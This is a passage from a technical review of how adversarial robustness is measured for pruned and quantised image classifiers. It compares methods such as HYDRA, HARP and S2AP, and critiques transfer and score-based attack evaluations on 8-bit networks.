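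The gap of 34 points at 2/255 is harder to dismiss. Sazdar and colleagues take it as a sign that the sparse network is intrinsically harder to attack, which may be true at small budgets. But they trained the mask for 100,000 steps to lower cross-entropy, which could also have enlarged the logits and weakened an attack that uses the same loss. They do not report results with restarts, a second loss or a gradient-free attack, any of which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

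Merkle and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests on normally trained networks. They applied nine pruning methods to four architectures, repeatedly halving the number of weights and retraining after each halving. They attacked every network with PGD for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Carlini-Wagner for $\ell_2$ and Brendel-Bethge for the number of changed pixels. The table shows results for a ResNet18 from which they removed the smallest weights across the whole network. Each figure is an average over five training runs, on 256 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

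| Sparsity | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | Carlini-Wagner, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57% | 34.77% | 21.64% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 37.73% | 24.30% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 34.69% | 18.75% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 25.78% | 14.69% |
| 93.75% | 86.01% | 15.78% | 9.22% |

Removing half the weights seems to help by about 3 points, but with so few images this could be chance. Removing 15 of every 16 weights more than halves accuracy under both attacks, while clean accuracy is slightly higher than before, so measuring only clean accuracy would miss the loss of robustness.

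One result from Merkle and colleagues looks suspicious. Some networks with many filters removed seemed more robust than the original under the Carlini-Wagner attack, although heavy pruning reduced robustness under PGD and Brendel-Bethge. They call this intriguing and ask for further research. Carlini-Wagner can return adversarial examples that are further from the original input than necessary, which makes a network look more robust than it is, and they ran no second $\ell_2$ attack to check its results.

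They also assumed that pruning doesn't cause gradient masking, so they left out gradient-free attacks. The assumption is reasonable for the deleted weights, but a retrained network may still have saturated logits. Their results support only the claim that light pruning does little harm to a network that was barely robust to begin with. They don't show that pruning works as a defence, since even the best network in the table kept under 38% accuracy at an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

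### How adversarial pruning chooses weights

Adversarial pruning methods start from the assumption that robustness has to come from adversarial training, and try to lose as little of it as possible. In principle, they look for the mask with the lowest loss on attacked images:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0\le k}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i),$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the weights that the mask keeps and $k$ is the number allowed. Piras and colleagues found 26 such methods. Fifteen prune after training, six look for a sparse network first and then train it, and five prune while they train.

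Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that the smallest weights aren't necessarily the least useful ones for robustness. Their method learns which weights to remove:

1. Train the full network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score proportional to its value, after dividing by the largest absolute weight in its layer.
3. On each forward pass, use only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. On the backward pass, update every score, including those of the weights left out, to lower the loss on adversarial examples.
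4. After 20 passes through the training data, fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially.

The four weights from the start of this section have initial scores in the proportions 1, −0.06, 0.38 and 0.03. If the layer may keep two weights, the method first keeps 0.8 and 0.3, as simple magnitude pruning would. If training then lowers the third score to 0.04, the weight of −0.05 replaces 0.3, although it has only a sixth of the magnitude. Step 3 needs a straight-through estimate because choosing the top scores isn't differentiable. The finished network has a fixed mask and doesn't contain that step, so the estimate can't interfere with later attacks.

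A VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 with 99% of its weights pruned by HYDRA had a robust accuracy of 41.7% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 starts. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, gave 34.1%, and training an equally sparse network from scratch gave 24.6%. HYDRA with random starting scores reached only about 36.5%. Much of its advantage over magnitude pruning therefore depends on how the scores are initialized.

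Sehwag and colleagues also showed that a pruning mask can create robustness if adversarial examples guide the search for it. They took a normally trained VGG-16 with 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and used HYDRA to remove half of its weights without changing the rest. The resulting network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD. Because the search used adversarial examples, this result doesn't support the claim that pruning on clean images is a defence.

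HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger proposed in 2023, uses similar scores but adds penalties to the loss so that it can also learn each layer's sparsity. For example, if the target is to remove 90% of the weights from two layers with 1,000 and 9,000 weights, HYDRA must keep 100 and 900, while HARP could keep 400 and 600 if the smaller layer matters more for robustness.

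FlyingBird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), needs only one training run. As Piras and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly deletes the smallest weights during adversarial training and restores the deleted weights with the largest gradients. A weight deleted early by mistake can therefore return, which HYDRA allows only until it fixes the mask. FlyingBird keeps the number of weights the same, but their distribution among the layers can change.

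### HYDRA's check with AutoAttack

A direct way to find out whether pruning makes attacks less reliable is to run a weaker and a stronger attack on the same network before and after pruning. Sehwag and colleagues did this for one VGG-16:

| Network | PGD, 50 steps and 10 starts | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.9% | 48.3% | 3.6 points |
| 95% of weights pruned | 48.7% | 44.8% | 3.9 points |

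The paper's text gives the second difference as 3.7 points. With either figure, PGD overstated robustness by nearly the same amount on both networks, so the estimated robustness lost to pruning hardly depends on the attack, at 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack. Raising the number of PGD starts to 100 lowered the dense network's measured robustness by 0.7 points and the pruned network's by 0.6.

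This is good evidence against pruning-specific masking in that network, but it covers only one architecture, one method and one sparsity. Certified results, which don't depend on the strength of an attack, add some support. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a small CIFAR-10 network trained so that a program could prove its robustness at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 45.5% before pruning and didn't fall at 90% sparsity, where it was 46–47%, but it dropped to 39.4% at 99% sparsity.

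In another experiment, they trained very small networks from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity, such a network kept 92% of the dense version's clean accuracy but only 74% of its robust accuracy. As in the tests by Merkle and colleagues, robust accuracy fell well before clean accuracy did.

### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Most adversarial pruning papers lack a comparison like HYDRA's. Piras and colleagues count only nine of the 26 methods as tested with AutoAttack, although their table marks ten. A few of the papers predate AutoAttack. The others mostly relied on PGD, in three cases with fewer than 10 steps. Even researchers who used AutoAttack often ran it on a few selected networks and reported PGD for the rest. Only the HYDRA paper tested several budgets.

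Piras and colleagues therefore retrained the networks themselves. They could use the code of 11 methods. Ten prune individual weights and four remove whole filters; three do both. They applied each to a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at three sparsities. This made 168 planned networks, each to be tested with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set.

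The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for seven of the methods that prune individual weights. RADMM shrinks unhelpful weights during adversarial training, then deletes the smallest. PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one. TwinRep represents each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, which tends to push weights towards zero. RobustBird finds a sparse network early in training, then trains it from its initial weights.

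| Method, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, dense | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 | 79.42 / 42.02 |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 | 72.49 / 40.49 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 | 70.59 / 35.56 |
| RADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 | 57.69 / 31.30 |
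| TwinRep | – | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 | 69.95 / 38.49 |
| RobustBird | – | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 | 67.94 / 37.46 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 | 58.36 / 15.43 |

None of these networks collapsed under AutoAttack as Feature Scatter and similar defences did. At 90% sparsity, the four ResNet-18 networks with a dense starting point lost 0.7 to 4.1 points of robust accuracy. At 99%, the losses ranged from 4 points for HARP to more than 20 for PwoA. PwoA still had a clean accuracy of 76.33%, higher than HYDRA's, but its robust accuracy was about 10 points lower than HYDRA's.

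HARP's clean accuracy rose by about 2 points after pruning, while its robust accuracy fell by about 4. Part of that fall may be due to a different balance between clean and robust accuracy in fine-tuning, rather than to the removed weights.

Removing whole filters usually lowered robust accuracy more than removing individual weights. With filters removed at 90% sparsity on the ResNet-18, HARP kept a robust accuracy of 41.59% and RADMM 37.30%. TwinRep was an exception, with 44.30% when it removed filters and 42.93% when it removed individual weights.

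Some of the low scores may understate how well the methods perform. Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results of MAD and RST; their scores were around 5 and 15 points lower. They also had trouble training several methods on SVHN, and some results are missing there, so they drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

### A simple baseline

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods in the benchmark to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Both let sparsity differ between layers and adjust it as they prune. Piras and colleagues suspected that this flexibility mattered more than elaborate rules for choosing which individual weights to remove. They also pointed out that few papers compare their rule with the simplest one.

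They tested the idea by deleting the smallest weights in two ways. One removed the same share from every layer. The other used LAMP (layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning), which calculates a separate sparsity for each layer from its weights, without extra training. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Network and sparsity | Equal shares | LAMP | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
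| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% | 2.50 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57% | 39.94% | 2.37 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% | 6.94 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% | 4.58 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47% | 37.81% | 5.34 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% | 5.55 |

LAMP helped in every case, by 2.4 to 6.9 points. On the ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, it beat five of the ten more elaborate methods, including TwinRep, PwoA, MAD and RST, though the scores for MAD and RST are probably too low. Still, if researchers compare a method only with other complicated methods, they could easily credit its scoring rule for a benefit that comes from treating layers differently.

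### How far the published figures were too high

Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with PGD figures from the original papers. The table shows the ten comparisons for methods that prune individual weights, with the differences recalculated because the original table misprints two of them.

| Method and network | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Re-test, AutoAttack | Difference |
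|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| RADMM, ResNet-18 | 93.75%, re-test 90% | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
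| FlyingBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.45% | 43.95% | 4.50 |
| RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09% | 41.62% | 5.47 |
| RADMM, VGG-16 | 93.75%, re-test 90% | 45.00% | 39.92% | 5.08 |

Seven further comparisons, for filter pruning, gave differences of 1.7 to 3.3 points. The published figure was higher in all 17 comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.4 points, with a median of 3.3.

These differences combine the effects of the attack and of retraining, because Piras and colleagues tested new networks rather than those evaluated in the original papers. For RADMM, the sparsities also differ. This probably makes the error look too small, since the published network had fewer weights and should have been less robust.

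Retraining can matter as much as the attack. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, trained HARP and HYDRA again on CIFAR-10, this time using TRADES for every stage, and ran AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255. For the ResNet-18, the two sets of results were:

| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Benchmark | *S2AP* |
|---|---|---|
| HARP, 90% sparsity | 45.40% | 49.47% |
| HARP, 99% sparsity | 45.50% | 42.24% |
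| HYDRA, 90% sparsity | 43.34% | 46.76% |
| HYDRA, 99% sparsity | 38.80% | 36.10% |

Both columns use the same attack, but the figures differ by 3 to 4 points in either direction. HARP loses nothing between 90% and 99% sparsity in the benchmark, but loses 7 points in the later paper. A 3-point gap between a published figure and a re-test of a retrained network is therefore weak evidence that the original attack failed, although retraining alone can't easily explain 17 gaps in the same direction.

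HYDRA's own check avoids this problem because it ran both attacks on the same network. It also gave an error of a little under 4 points, close to the median drop of 3.9 points that Croce and Hein found for dense models. On this evidence, weak attacks overstate robustness about as much for adversarially pruned networks as for dense ones.

The errors changed the methods' measured robustness more than their ranking. FlyingBird led every comparison in the table before and after the re-test. The other methods also kept their ranks on the VGG-16 and on the ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. The ranking changed only on the ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, where TwinRep fell from second to fourth. The re-test put RADMM, RobustBird and TwinRep within 0.8 points of one another there, and differences in training could easily reverse an order that close. Croce and Hein's re-test of dense defences changed their ranking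 much more.

### Robustness curves that cross

The ranking of these methods depends more clearly on the budget than on whether the attack is PGD or AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues used HO-FMN, a minimum-norm attack, to plot curves for HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird on CIFAR-10. They tuned the attack on 2,048 images per network and ran it on the remaining test images.

HARP was the most robust at small budgets. FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at all larger budgets. A benchmark that reports only the standard budget therefore shows FlyingBird where it compares best with the other methods.

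Clean accuracy explains at least the left end of the curves, because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero. For the ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. HYDRA's curve starts lowest but falls more slowly. Based on these curves, HARP is the better choice when most images are clean and attacks are very faint, while HYDRA is better against larger perturbations.

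The right-hand end of the curves needs more caution because HO-FMN follows gradients, and a single minimum-norm attack can miss nearby adversarial examples more often on one network than on another. Running AutoAttack at two or three other budgets would show whether the curves still cross under a different set of attacks.

### S2AP

Methods that learn scores have a weakness at the cut-off. If the last weight kept has a score of 0.101 and the first weight dropped has 0.100, a tiny update swaps them. With millions of weights, many such swaps can happen at once, so the mask may keep changing during the search. S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning) looks for scores at which small shifts don't raise the loss much:

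$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\; \hat L\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,\,k)\big).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the loss on adversarial examples, $M$ keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and $z$ is a shift in the scores. The constant $\gamma$ limits the shift in each layer $l$ to a small fraction of the size of that layer's scores, 0.1% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At each iteration, the method shifts the scores one step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted scores, uses it to update the scores, and then removes the shift. The method can be added to HARP, HYDRA or any other score-based method. Fine-tuning applies the same idea to the surviving weights.

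Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 for every robustness measurement in the 2025 paper, so interpreting its results doesn't require the guesswork that the older PGD figures do. S2AP changes only how training chooses and adjusts the weights. It adds nothing to the finished network that could block a gradient, unlike MeanSparse, whose similar-sized gains disappeared under BPDA.

The gains themselves are small. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised average robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered three architectures, four sparsities and both HARP and HYDRA. The paper describes improvements of up to 2 points, but the largest in its main CIFAR-10 table is 1.3. Results for the ResNet-18 with HARP are typical:

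| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86% | 50.10% |
| 90% | 49.47% | 50.34% |
| 95% | 48.29% | 49.50% |
| 99% | 42.24% | 42.98% |

Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation the paper reports for each figure, but so many gains in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The results may be slightly biased, since Piras and colleagues chose $\gamma$ for the highest robust accuracy.

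Results on SVHN were much less consistent. S2AP did worse in 4 of 24 comparisons, and some of the changes were implausibly large for such a small adjustment. For a WideResNet pruned with HYDRA, S2AP lowered robust accuracy from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95% sparsity but raised it from 31.24% to 42.43% at 99%. The original HYDRA figures for this network also fluctuate as sparsity rises, so unstable training is a more likely explanation than any property of the masks.

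The paper also reports results for the masks before fine-tuning. On a VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 24.22% with HARP's mask and 36.41% with the mask from HARP plus S2AP. Adversarial fine-tuning raised these figures to 41.38% and 42.04%, shrinking the gap from about 12 percentage points to less than 1.

Piras and colleagues believe theirs is the first adversarial pruning work to include a vision transformer. They pruned a small one with HYDRA, and S2AP raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 to 1.4 points at three moderate sparsities. The transformer was much less robust than the convolutional networks, with at most 27.85% robust accuracy under AutoAttack even when it kept 80% of the weights in its pruned layers. They left HARP out of this test because its way of setting each layer's sparsity doesn't directly apply to transformers.

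## Attacks transferred from another model

A compressed model usually has an uncompressed original with ordinary gradients. An evaluator can attack the original, save the altered images and test the compressed model on them. This is called a transfer attack, and it needs no gradients from the compressed model.

It works as far as the two models respond to the same changes. Suppose the evaluator takes one FGSM step on the original, whose gradient is $h$, and let $g$ be the compressed model's true slope over a step of that size. The step raises the compressed model's loss by about

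$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(h_i) = (2a-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

where $a$ is the share of $\sum_i|g_i|$ that comes from pixel values where the two signs agree. A direct step with a perfect gradient would have $a=1$. With $a=0.9$, the transferred step has 80% of that effect, and with $a=0.5$ it has none.

Adding transferred images to a direct attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but never raise it. If they succeed where the direct attack fails, they also show that the direct attack is flawed, possibly because of gradient masking. Transfer alone is a weak attack, since high accuracy against it may mean only that the two models differ.

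### Transfer between dense, pruned and quantised networks

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) ran direct attacks as well as transfers in both directions. They pruned individual weights from two small networks, LeNet5 for MNIST and CifarNet for CIFAR-10. Separately, they rounded weights and activations to fixed-point numbers. They retrained the networks after each change. The attacks were DeepFool and two iterative versions of FGSM, one using the sign of the gradient and the other using the raw gradient.

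Adversarial examples transferred easily between the originals and lightly pruned networks. Those made on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the originals, but the sparse networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy. Quantisation above 8 bits made almost no difference to transfer. At 4 bits, most of the attacks transferred slightly less well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their 4-bit format clips large values. If a layer can store nothing above 1, an attack that raises an activation from 0.8 to 3 in the original can raise it only to 1 in the compressed network.

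These results show that compression does little to prevent transferred attacks, so somebody who buys a device can use its compressed model to prepare attacks on the maker's other models. They don't show how robust any of the networks is, because the researchers were interested in relative behaviour and used fixed attack settings without tuning them. DeepFool also performed poorly when they ran it directly on quantised networks, probably because its small steps didn't reach the next rounding level.

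In the same study, only 7% of DeepFool examples for LeNet5 and 60% for CifarNet transferred to a second network with the same design but a different random initialization. An evaluator should therefore generate attacks on the compressed model's own uncompressed original where possible, rather than on another network of the same design.

### Pruned models tested only by transfer

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, made adversarial examples on base models and tested them on pruned versions, but didn't attack the pruned networks directly. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four normally trained architectures and concluded that pruning doesn't undermine robustness. The ResNet50 results on CIFAR-10 show why the design can't support that conclusion.

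| Accuracy | Base model | 30% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.1% | 82.0% | 70.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner examples | 68.3% | 72.7% | 60.4% |
| PGD examples | 7.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% |

The PGD budget was 0.3, or about 77/255, more than nine times the usual one. It pushed every network's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, so the results can't reveal differences in robustness. Carlini-Wagner, with only 10 iterations, was too weak. It lowered each network's accuracy by about 10 points, so the differences between networks under this attack almost exactly match their differences in clean accuracy. Vora and colleagues show that an attacker with only the base model can fool the pruned ones, but whether pruning made the networks easier to attack directly remains open.

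A pruned network can resist its original's adversarial examples and still be fragile. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, built such networks deliberately. They made adversarial examples on the original network and gave each weight $\theta_n$ the score

$$s(\theta_n) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\partial L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)}{\partial \theta_n}.$$

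They then removed the weights with the lowest scores, those whose increase would most raise the loss on the attacked images, and fine-tuned the rest on clean images. When they ranked weights across the whole network, accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the original network was never far below clean accuracy for four CIFAR-10 architectures, even with 31 of every 32 weights removed. But when they ran PGD directly on the pruned networks, at the same budget of 8/255, none kept enough accuracy to count as defended.

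The transfer test was also unusually favourable to this method. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the test examples by attacking the unpruned model on training images, and the same kind of examples had guided the pruning. The pruned model still had adversarial examples, but they were different ones, so an evaluation that used only transferred attacks would have made the defence look strong.

There is less evidence on vision transformers. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, couldn't get gradients from their 8-bit models in PyTorch, so they used rotations and shifts, salt-and-pepper noise, and blends with random noise. They report that the quantised models were more vulnerable than the originals, and that examples made on quantised models transferred better than examples made on the originals. They explain the second result by saying that quantised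 models are more robust and so produce stronger examples, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Because these attacks cover only a few simple kinds of distortion, they provide little evidence about robustness to an optimised change within a small $\varepsilon$.

### 8-bit networks for microcontrollers

Transfer was much more informative in a study of networks for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and household devices. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested networks that store weights and activations as 8-bit or 16-bit integers. This format doesn't allow exact gradients, so the only direct attacks on the integer networks were ones that use scores or labels. The white-box attacks were run on the full-precision original, and the resulting images were then tested on the integer networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the 8-bit network scored 87.5%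 on clean images.

| Attack | Original, attacked directly | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, images made on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square Attack, $\ell_2$ | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

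Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust than more precise ones, but the table suggests a measurement failure instead. The $\ell_\infty$ Square Attack had a budget of 0.015, or nearly 4/255, while AutoAttack had only 0.004, about 1/255. A larger budget can't raise robust accuracy, so AutoAttack's result implies that robust accuracy at 0.015 is at most about 10%. The direct Square Attack overstated it by more than 70 points.

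Coarse output scores may be the cause, since Square Attack uses no gradients. Suppose the network returns probabilities in steps of 1/256. With two classes, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero whenever the logit margin exceeds about 6.2. A random change that cuts the margin from 12 to 8 brings the image closer to misclassification, but the attack discards it because the scores stay the same. The full-precision original returns finer scores, so the same search works there. The Boundary Attack fits this explanation because it needs no scores. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original image.

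The Boundary Attack's examples for the 8-bit network had an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.38, compared with 0.19 for the original network. Costa and Pinto take this as a sign that quantisation moves images away from the decision boundary. But these distances are only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, and the transferred AutoAttack images fooled the 8-bit network on most of the test set at an average distance of 0.17.

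DeepFool attacks can also fail to transfer because they stop just past the original model's boundary, and a slight shift in that boundary can put the image back on the correct side. DeepFool's average distance of 0.08, spread evenly over 3,072 values, is about 0.37 of a pixel step, which disappears when the image is rounded to whole steps. The same calculation gives 0.78 of a step for AutoAttack. An attack meant for transfer should use its whole budget, and the evaluator should round the attacked images before counting successes.

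Costa and Pinto report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the original CIFAR-10 network and those of both integer versions, after converting the integer versions back to full precision. This is hard to believe, because unrelated gradients would make transfer nearly useless, yet AutoAttack transferred almost perfectly. The similarity was 0.00 even for the 16-bit version, so a fault in the conversion or the measurement seems more likely than a real difference.

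### Attacking through a trained copy

Huckelberry and colleagues assumed an attacker who has neither the original nor the scores, only the 8-bit device and its answers. The attack has three steps:

1. Show the device 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and record its labels.
2. Fine-tune a full-precision network on those labels. The copies gave the same answer as the device on 83–84% of images.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on the copy at 8/255, and show the results to the device.

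They repeated the procedure on a full-precision version of the target, using 1,000 test images.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 8-bit target | Full-precision target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| FGSM through a copy | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| PGD through a copy | 38.0% | 40.2% |

PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 47.3 points. The best score-based attack in the paper's comparison, the $\ell_2$ Square Attack, lowered accuracy by 19.7 points. Huckelberry and colleagues didn't run that attack themselves but took the figure from Costa and Pinto, who had trained their own network with the same design and measured a fall from 87.5% to 67.8%. The largest change to a single value in that attack averaged 0.22, seven times 8/255, while the $\ell_\infty$ version had about half the budget of the new attack. The gap of nearly 28 points therefore reflects differences in the attacks, networks and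 perturbation limits.

The full-precision column is more useful because it tests what Huckelberry and colleagues argue, that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The attack lowered both networks' accuracy about equally, and chance could explain the 2-point difference under PGD. The effect of the older attacks did change with precision. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the $\ell_\infty$ Square Attack lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 82.2 points and the 8-bit network's by 5.2. The simplest reading is that both networks are fragile and the score-based attack stopped working on the 8-bit one.

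Attacks transferred from a trained copy can be weaker than other attacks. On Visual Wake Words, where the task is to detect whether a photograph contains a person, the copy attack lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by at most 12.7 points, compared with 26.4 for the $\ell_2$ Square Attack.

Even the 38.0% is probably far too high. Huckelberry and colleagues didn't use a straight-through estimate to run a direct gradient attack on a simulated 8-bit model, and they didn't transfer images from the actual original model. Costa and Pinto did transfer AutoAttack images from the original, which left 9.8% accuracy at an eighth of the perturbation budget, although on a separately trained network. An outsider may have to train a copy of the original, but an evaluator who owns the model can attack the original itself, which is a much better source of transferred images.

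### Which model to test

The evaluator can test the integer model that runs on the device, its floating-point simulation, or both. People will use the integer model, but only the simulation provides gradients for an attack. The simulation's rounding and clipping may not exactly match the device's.

When the simulation is missing, it may be possible to rebuild a differentiable model from the deployed file. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this for 226 of 244 models they extracted from Android apps. Their tool turns the stored integers back into real-valued weights and replaces activation rounding with division, addition and clipping, all of which have usable slopes. For nine classifiers, the accuracy of the rebuilt and deployed versions differed by at most 1.4 points.

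Zhou and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the rebuilt models and tried them on the deployed ones. For an ImageNet classifier at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, PGD examples from the rebuilt model succeeded on 99.65% of the images that the deployed model had classified correctly. Examples from a similar public model, fine-tuned for the task, succeeded on 10.23%. The paper's headline instead compares that 10.23% with 89.03% at a budget of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change only six values by one step each in an 8-bit image. The comparison at equal budgets is safer, and it shows how much a poor stand-in can overstate robustness.

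For a quantised model, the evaluator should run gradient attacks on both the simulation and the full-precision original. The evaluator then rounds the resulting images to whole pixel values, checks that they are still within the budget and runs them through the integer model. The evaluator should also attack the integer model directly, using its scores or labels. The reported robust accuracy should be the share of test images that the integer model classifies correctly under every attack.

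Replaying saved images takes little time even on slow hardware. Based on the timings of Huckelberry and colleagues, each image takes about 0.03 seconds on their fastest board and 0.24 on their slowest, so 10,000 images take between 6 and 41 minutes. Running Square Attack's full 5,000 queries on each of those images would take about 19 days on the fastest board. Square Attack is therefore better run on a sample of the images, or on an ordinary computer that reproduces the chip's integer arithmetic.

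If many images fool the simulation but not the device, that doesn't yet show that the device is more robust. The examples may lie so close to the simulation's boundary that a small rounding difference makes them fail. The evaluator can test this by continuing the attack after the first error, so that the wrong class leads by a wider margin. At 8 bits the two versions may hardly differ, as Rehman and Shafique found with their brain-signal classifier. At lower precision, each rounding step is larger, so the evaluator has less reason to assume that the versions agree.
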